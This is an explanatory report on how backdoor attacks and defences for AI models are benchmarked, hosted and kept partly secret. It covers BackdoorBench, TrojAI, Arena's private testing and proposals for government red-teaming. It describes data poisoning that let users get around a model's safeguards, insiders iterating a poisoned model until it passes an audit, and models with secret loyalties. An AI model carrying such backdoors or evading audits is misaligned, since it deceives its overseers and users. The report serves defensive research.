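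AI can also help find errors. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath after an AI-assisted audit, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI's FrontierMath Audit Found Errors in 42% of Problems*.

Rebuilding a published method, which neither job involves, is harder to check. If an agent's version of a defence fails to stop an attack, the defence may be weak or the agent may have made a mistake. A mistake in an attack could do more damage, because it might make every defence in the row look good.

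Organisers could measure this risk using methods that already have reliable code. They would give the agent the paper, block its access to the original code, and run the agent's version and the original on about 20 cells. The two versions' results should differ no more than repeated runs of the original do. Some of the cells should not appear in the paper, because otherwise the agent could adjust its settings until it matched the published numbers.

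Even a perfect agent would reduce only the cost of labour, not of computing. Suppose a programmer needs 40 hours at $75 an hour to add a defence to the shared code, and an agent cuts this to five hours of checking. Excluding the agent's fees, the new column would cost $3,255 instead of $5,880, a saving of 45%. If each cell needed five runs, computing would cost $14,400 and the agent would reduce the total by only 15%.

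### What each cell should record

Checking a result years later requires far more than two percentages. The table shows an invented record for a single cell.

| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Attack success 4.2%, clean accuracy 90.1%; file of all answers attached |
| Result with no defence | Attack success 98.7%, clean accuracy 92.8% |
| Result with no attack | Clean accuracy 93.5% before the defence and 91.0% after |
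| Threat model | Attacker changes only training data; defender has the finished model and 2,500 clean pictures |
| Code | Exact versions of the attack, defence and scoring scripts, and of all other software |
| Data and models | File locations, with a checksum for each file |
| Settings | Full list of values, chosen on a practice backdoor before the test |
| Random seeds | 0 to 4, with a separate result for each |
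| Run time and hardware | 48 minutes per run on one A100 GPU |
| Who and when | Defence's inventors, 3 March 2026; organisers repeated seed 2 on 20 March |
| Corrections | None |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If somebody changes the file, the code no longer matches, so a reader can tell whether a model is the one that produced the result.

Existing resources record some of the items on this list. NIST's *Results* describes fields for each detector's scores, run time, errors, and the dates of the submitted file and the test. Rows preserved from Hugging Face's leaderboard include each model's numerical precision and a 40-character code for its exact version. A table should also record the hardware used. TrojAI's test machine began with six V100 GPUs and later had four newer A100s, so run times from before and after the upgrade are not directly comparable.

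BackdoorBench publishes much of this too, but its software is getting old. The installation instructions in its repository use Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in October 2024. They also offer a ready-made package on TestPyPI, a test site that may delete old packages. Saving all the required software in one container, as TrojAI's teams did, would give later researchers a better chance of running BackdoorBench.

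### Which backdoor resources are still active?

On the BackdoorBench website, Wu and colleagues promise continuous updates, but the front page has no dates. In November 2025, the repository still listed fewer methods than the journal article published in August. The team had also replaced a dead link to its backdoored models. The replacement suggests somebody was still answering users, but the dead link shows how easily the models, the most expensive part of the benchmark, can become unavailable.

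Li and colleagues also promised to keep adding attacks and defences to BackdoorLLM. The project's Hugging Face page was online in June 2026, but its latest activity was a member's papers on other subjects. A page can stay online for years without anyone adding a result, so these are weak signs that either project is being maintained.

OpenBackdoor is a 2022 toolkit for attacks and defences on text. In a record from spring 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, dated the toolkit's last code change to 10 April 2023. The project then had 17 unresolved issues, which are public questions or bug reports. Six users were still interested enough to open 12 issues in the year to about November 2024, but nobody submitted any code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / thunlp / openbackdoor issue stats*.

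TrojAI has ended, but much of its material survives. Its leaderboard is a static web page with a menu of archived rounds, so it can stay online without the test machine. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* was still online in July 2026 and listed rounds up to December 2024. It is unclear whether the test server still accepts detectors. NIST's *License* allows its staff to use submitted detectors for internal, unpublished experiments, so outsiders may have to ask the teams for copies.

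NIST also released the models it had left out of the rounds. Its catalogue entry, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (30 May 2025), warns that the models "should not be considered high quality". More than half come from the March 2021 sentiment round, which included mislabelled models, so users should check the labels. The entry has a permanent identifier, but the 1.2 terabytes of files are in a Google Drive folder and could disappear even if the entry remains.

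The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page still listed the contest's remaining materials in August 2026. A similar page for NIST's test set from August 2024, updated on 4 September 2026, links to the data. Releasing test models lets other researchers study them, but nobody can use them for a secret test again, so anyone who restarted the contest would have to train new ones.

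### Two results pages that closed

The Open LLM Leaderboard closed despite its popularity. By mid-2024, a year after its launch, it had attracted over two million visitors and tested more than 7,500 models, according to Latent Space. In January 2025, T145 asked in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?* about a backlog, and the team replied that its computing cluster was full. Hugging Face published the corrected maths scores on 14 February and retired the leaderboard about a month later, around 13 March according to a farewell post by a user, Quazim0t0.

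The next day, burtenshaw recommended several specialised leaderboards and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". Some users disagreed. One complained that people who trained their own models had lost the place to compare them with everybody else's, and suggested a paid leaderboard for big models, since they cost more to test. Computing costs may have contributed to the closure, given the backlog, but that is a guess.

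Hugging Face preserved the results. Its *OpenEvals* page lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models, and links to the data. A separate collection, the *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, has 7,059 datasets from the first version.

Papers with Code closed much more abruptly. It linked machine-learning papers to their code and collected reported results in leaderboards that anyone could help update. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018, Facebook (now Meta) bought it in December 2019, and it closed on 24 July 2025, according to Coursera. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026), an account by a rival site, dates the closure to 24–25 July and reports that Meta gave no warning. Meta's reasons are unclear. Users first saw error messages, and within days the address redirected to Hugging Face's page of trending papers. The site had 9,327 leaderboards when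 it closed.

An archive of the old data survives, and Hugging Face announced a partnership with Meta on a replacement the day after the closure. A revived Papers with Code now indexes more than 110,000 papers for search, according to a summary of Rogge's *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*. But a search index doesn't replace the leaderboards people had compiled over seven years, and old links to them no longer lead to the results.

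The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gave its users more warning, announcing on its *Leaderboards* site that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025. It would then stop accepting submissions, but it planned to keep showing past results. A backdoor table could close the same way at little cost. The saved answers for BackdoorBench's entire main grid would fit on a memory stick, though the backdoored models would still need a host willing to store them.

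## Who should run a shared table, and what should stay private?

A shared table of backdoor results needs a host that can pay for it, treat rival methods fairly, obtain strong models to test and maintain the table for years. The host also has to decide how much to publish, because results that help a defender choose a method can also help an attacker evade that method.

### Five possible hosts

A university group, like the one that started BackdoorBench, can set up a table quickly and has no product to sell. But its students graduate and its researchers move on to other topics. A popular project can also leave its university and become a company. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks chatbots by users' votes. It started at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. By June 2026 it had raised $250 million, according to The Next Web (2026). That much money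 pays for upkeep, but investors expect a return, and a specialised table of backdoor defences is unlikely to attract as much.

A government institute can pay for secret tests, as NIST and IARPA did in TrojAI, but those contests ended with the programme. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI seemed to be "ending too soon", though other US research programmes were looking to continue its work. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies sell.

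An industry consortium spreads the cost among many organisations. MLCommons, for example, runs MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware and software can train and run AI models, and AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots. Its members can contribute expertise and equipment, but many compete with one another.

An AI developer has the best access to its own models and the strongest reason to make them look good. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, Google let outside organisations test one of its Gemini models without Google seeing their questions. A developer can also close a public service without warning, as Meta did with Papers with Code.

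An independent non-profit has no shareholders, but it still needs donors and has to ask developers for access to their models. It can also have a conflict of interest if it trains its own models, as Ai2 does, although Ai2 handled the end of its leaderboards well.

| Host | Example | Usual funding | Neutrality | Access to strong models | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | BackdoorBench | Research grants | No product, but members invent methods | Mostly public models | Depends on a few people |
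| Government institute | TrojAI | Public budget | No product in the contest | Good if developers cooperate | Ends with the programme |
| Industry consortium | MLCommons | Members and sponsors | Rivals check one another | Good through members | Survives the loss of one member |
| AI developer | Google's pilot | Company budget | Weak for its own models | Best for its own models | Depends on company priorities |
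| Independent non-profit | Ai2's leaderboards | Donations and grants | Good if it ranks nothing of its own | Needs permission | Depends on donors |

Dividing the work would avoid some of these weaknesses. University groups could propose attacks and defences, a consortium or non-profit could maintain the public table, and a government institute could hold the secret tests. Developers could supply models without choosing the tests. One organisation would still need the final say on each published number, or disputes between hosts could drag on.

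### How MLCommons settles arguments between rivals

MLPerf is a useful model for a backdoor table because companies with a lot of money at stake have to agree on its results. The rules described here applied to its v4.0 training round, and MLCommons may have changed them since.

The host of a shared table first has to decide what to include. A new MLPerf test needs a detailed proposal, approval from an advisory board and acceptance by the working group that will use it. Planning starts about 28 weeks before the submission deadline, and a group can add at most two tests per round. The host of a backdoor benchmark could set a similar limit to match its computing budget. It should also publish its reasons for rejecting a method, so that readers don't assume nobody proposed it.

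The host decides who may submit. MLPerf entrants must register at least eight weeks before the deadline, sign a licence agreement and start attending meetings. These requirements suit large companies but would discourage a student who has found a way to break the top-ranked defence. TrojAI asked only for a contact at the team's institution. The host of a backdoor benchmark could accept attacks from anyone who supplies working code, and keep stricter identity checks for people who need secret material.

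MLPerf entrants run the tests themselves and submit their code and logs. Each entrant must review at least one rival's submission, and anyone who objects must cite the lines of code and the rule they break. If the review committee can't agree, the entrants vote, with one vote per organisation. They can vote on their own results because MLCommons relies on "balance of interests" rather than on "avoiding conflict of interest".

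Having entrants review each other's work could work well for backdoors, because people who invent attacks want defences to fail and people who invent defences want them to succeed. The host could ask an attack's inventor to review each new defence, and a defence's inventor to review each new attack. But the balance depends on having enough independent entrants. If three of five voters came from allied laboratories, they could win every vote.

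Some of MLPerf's other rules would be dangerous in a backdoor table. Entrants can vote by a two-thirds majority to exclude a submission as deceptive or "not of interest to the community". Defence developers could use this rule to remove an attack that embarrassed them all. Entrants also receive a summary of the results on submission day and can withdraw any of their own until the third week of review. A backdoor host should keep these results in the table and mark them as withdrawn, because buyers often need to see failures most.

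After publication, any MLCommons member can challenge a result for breaking the rules if fixing it would lower performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the complaint. If they take it up, an investigator with no conflict of interest writes a short, confidential report that includes the accused entrant's response. The host of a backdoor benchmark could copy this procedure but should accept complaints from anyone. It should also publish the findings, because if an attack's code was faulty, readers need to know which other results in the table used it.

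Organisers also have to decide what to do about results they haven't checked. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a result that nobody submitted for review counts as unverified. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, also from MLCommons, are much stricter and prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results. This stops companies from advertising the best of their practice runs, but it also stops outside researchers from publishing a test that contradicts the official score. For a backdoor table, an "unverified" label is the better choice.

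### What private testing did to a chatbot ranking

Unequal access can distort a ranking even if the organisers calculate every score correctly. Arena users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena then turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from their match results.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested several versions of a model under anonymous names and published only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions and Google tested 10. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

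Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can pick its best score benefits from the noise. The reported margins of about 22 points imply a random error with a standard deviation of about 11. If a company tested identical copies and kept the highest score, that score would on average be too high by:

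best of 2 copies: 0.56 × 11 ≈ 6 points  
best of 27 copies: 2.0 × 11 ≈ 22 points

The multipliers are the average highest values among 2 and 27 random draws from a normal distribution. The calculation includes only the effect of luck, and the advantage shrinks as more votes come in. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes accumulate.

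The size of the effect in the paper's simulation is less certain. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing 10 versions gains about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 gains about 50. Arena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence that selection matters, but two copies are too few to measure how much it matters.

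Private testing can also help a company find a version that Arena's users really do prefer, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. But a model can improve on Arena without improving elsewhere, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises this concern about models that overfit to the formats and topics popular on the site.

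Access to users' prompts may add to this advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to Arena's own ranking.

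Arena also disputed the charge of favouritism. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer, and that it had helped Cohere test nine such models. Even if the rules were the same for everyone, companies that tested more versions had more chances to get a high score by luck.

A separate dispute involved Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to users. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the version that the public could download.

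Arena has since adopted some of the changes its critics wanted. Under the policy Arena (2026) published on 30 April, a model tested before release has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough new votes. Arena removes an early-release model if the public version differs, and it lists the models it has retired from voting. But developers can still test several versions privately, and Arena shares those scores only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time.

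A backdoor contest could have the same problem if a company tested 20 settings of its scanner and published only the best result. The host should give every entrant the same number of private attempts, publish all the scores and calculate the final score on new models. That last step costs more than it does for Arena, whose users supply new votes for free, because the host has to train the new models.

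### When the host has a method in the table

People who build benchmarks often invent attacks or defences too, as Yige Li did with BackdoorLLM and LoRA-Patch. Because they know the benchmark well, they can tune a method for it more easily than an outsider can, though this doesn't mean their results are wrong.

Critics have conflicts of interest too. Several Cohere researchers co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and Cohere's models compete on Arena. They disclose this in the paper and explain that the study grew out of their experience of submitting models, so readers can take the conflict into account when they judge the evidence.

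Sponsorship can affect which companies appear in a table, even if it doesn't affect the scores. For the first version of AILuminate, the organisers chose companies of wide public interest and worked with them to pick models to test. They also offered sponsors a place in the public results, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. The table should show which entries came from sponsors, because a company that expects a bad score may not ask for a place.

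An outside team should run the host's own methods, using settings fixed in advance and the same amount of tuning as for every other method. Banning these methods would be simpler but would sometimes leave out the best defence. The table should name beside each score any inventor, employer or funder with a stake in the result. Anyone who can see a round's secret test models should not enter a method in that round.

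### What attackers could learn

Publishing code and data lets outsiders find mistakes that the organisers missed, as Carlini did with DEEPSEC. Arena didn't publish a list of private models, so Singh and colleagues had to count them using 5,800 comparisons collected from the site.

Reese and colleagues explain that IARPA also published TrojAI's datasets and leaderboard because attackers keep inventing new methods, and the agency wanted ideas from researchers around the world. Keeping the programme secret would have limited it to ideas from the people it admitted.

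But an attacker can also use a public list of failed defences to decide what to try. The risk depends on which results are public. BackdoorBench tests published attacks on small images, so an attacker would learn little from it that isn't already in the original papers. TrojAI found that even the better detectors usually missed one type of phrase trigger, which is more useful to an attacker, particularly one who knows which detector a company uses.

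Attack code and backdoored models carry a different risk because people can reuse them directly. Someone could adapt the code for a new target or upload a backdoored research model under a misleading name. The host can't take the files back once people have downloaded them.

Tom Davidson suggests that AI companies may need to keep some details of their audits secret, even from many of their own staff. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which he presents as a rough research note, he considers attackers who include company insiders. If they could repeatedly test a poisoned model against the company's audit, they might find a version that passes. Davidson suggests this secrecy only if research shows that such attackers have a strong advantage.

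He also proposes experiments that could test this, in which a blue team fixes its methods for finding poisoned data and models, and a red team tries to get an attack past them. The red team then gets more help, such as the chance to practise against the audit. A host could use this design to measure how much secrecy helps.

Suppose auditors catch 90% of attacks by a red team that knows nothing about their methods, and 85% by a team that has the full audit code. Secrecy adds only five points, so publishing the code would probably be worthwhile. If the second figure were 30%, publishing would be reckless, but the company should also look for a better audit, since one leak could cut the current one's detection rate to 30%.

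Researchers must also decide what to share about model organisms, which are models given a known flaw so that others can practise finding it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for sharing such models under responsible disclosure standards. In a discussion of the agenda, one of its authors suggested releasing models that covertly serve a person or state, along with studies of those models, but withholding the methods used to make them.

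This would let other teams test detectors without giving them a recipe. But the training method can strongly affect the result, as it did in AuditBench. Without knowing the method, other researchers couldn't tell whether a detector had found a secret loyalty or a side effect of one kind of training. The team could publish a broad description, such as "fine-tuned on documents", and give the full recipe to a few independent reviewers.

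### Between open and secret

Several designs let hosts publish some material and protect the rest. The table rates each on how well it lets outsiders verify the results and keeps useful details from attackers.

| Design | Verification | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set | Outsiders can submit methods but can't inspect the test | Good until the test leaks |
| Delayed release | Full, but late | Good only until the release date |
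| Vetted access | Only approved researchers can check | Depends on every approved person |
| Scores without attack details | Weak, because readers must trust the host | Better, though scores can still reveal weak spots |
| Double-blind test | Outsiders can run their own test but can't inspect the model | Good for both the test and the model |

Hidden tests need to be replaced regularly. According to MLCommons, AILuminate has a small public set of prompts, a larger practice set that developers can request, and a secret official set. MLCommons' *Technical Users* also describes an online practice test for developers that uses about half of the full prompt set and the same private scoring system. Repeated practice could therefore reveal a good deal about the official test. In April 2026, MLCommons (2026) described a new system for refreshing the prompts, with quality checks and records that auditors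 can inspect.

A hidden set must also be varied. In a 2024 contest on reconstructing triggers that people can recognise, the organisers told competitors about 12 of the 16 backdoors in a network and kept the other four secret. Reese and colleagues report that all four secret triggers were everyday objects, such as a spoon or a carrot. The contest also used patches and visual styles as triggers, so the hidden set tested only one of the three trigger types.

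The organisers later named the four secret triggers, which let others check the results. The host of a backdoor benchmark could do the same with new attacks, announcing a release date when it publishes the scores. The delay helps only if defenders use it. If the attack defeats a scanner that companies rely on, the scanner's developers need the details immediately, and their customers need at least a warning.

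The host should share attack code and the recipes for dangerous model organisms only with vetted researchers. It would need clear entry criteria and a way to appeal, because otherwise it could turn away its critics. It should also admit some researchers with no ties to the companies whose methods they will check.

Publishing scores without attack details is the weakest option for verification, but a host can make cheating harder by publishing a checksum of the hidden files before the test. When the host later releases the files or shows them to an auditor, anyone with access can confirm that they weren't changed after the results came in. The checksum can't show that the test was fair, so an independent reviewer should also inspect the files.

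Google's pilot addressed a different problem, which is that an outside evaluator normally has to show the developer its questions or get a copy of the model. Isaac and colleagues put the questions and the model in a secure computing environment, where the evaluator couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. Google's partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, OpenMined and AVERI. The system ran on Google's own cloud, so outsiders relied partly on technology from the company whose model they were testing, though cryptographic checks reduced how much they had to trust it.

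Asking a model questions is unlikely to be enough to find a backdoor, because the evaluator would have to guess the trigger. The same kind of environment could instead run a scanner that reads the weights and releases only the result. The evaluator would also need proof that the tested model is the one customers use, because the Llama 4 dispute showed that this can't be assumed. A checksum of the weights could provide that proof.

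These designs work best together. A host could immediately publish results for old attacks on research models, hold back details of new attacks until a fixed date, and restrict instructions for the most dangerous attacks to vetted researchers. It should review each restriction regularly, because details that have become widely known no longer need protection.

### What governments could do

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that the US government should do more to protect AI systems from secret changes. They cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a state or organised group could do much more damage, and make four proposals.

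First, they want the government to organise red-team exercises. Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models, using separate test equipment to avoid ruining a real training run. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for leading developers with large federal contracts.

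Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a US government team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and infrastructure. The team's success exposed serious weaknesses and eventually led to the creation of US Cyber Command. But Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to run a realistic exercise for poisoned pretraining data, because later training might remove the backdoor. If it didn't, the company might have to start training again at enormous cost.

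They would classify the results so that attackers couldn't use them as a guide, and share anonymised lessons with the participating companies. This protects the companies but gives buyers and outside researchers almost nothing to check. The government could publish a little more at low risk, such as how many attacks the exercises included and what share the defenders caught.

Second, NIST would write voluntary security standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would protect against attackers with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million, and the highest against states with up to $1 billion and 1,000 people working over several years. A backdoor table could use similar levels to describe its attacks. At present, a defence that stops a low-budget attack can look as good as one that survives months of work by experts.

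Third, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies could share information about attacks. The White House had already proposed a centre for organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure, and Banerjee and Aarne want it to also include the companies that build the models. They also want legal protection for sharing details of data poisoning, because existing exemptions from competition law may not cover this. The centre could hold the restricted part of a backdoor table, but independent researchers would need access to it.

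Fourth, government research agencies would hire three programme managers to work on finding compromised models, securing AI infrastructure and using untrusted models safely. The first programme would build on TrojAI and set red teams against blue teams. This proposal is the most likely to produce new public results, provided the agency pays for upkeep after the contests end.

Banerjee and Aarne write that no existing framework gives concrete guidance on protecting the integrity of AI systems. That leaves open whether any law or official standard in force in 2026 requires backdoor testing, because a law can require companies to guard against tampering without explaining how. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a red team or certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. Buyers can require backdoor tests in their contracts without waiting for a law,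 and Banerjee and Aarne note that the US government's purchasing power gives it a strong means of persuading suppliers to adopt better security.
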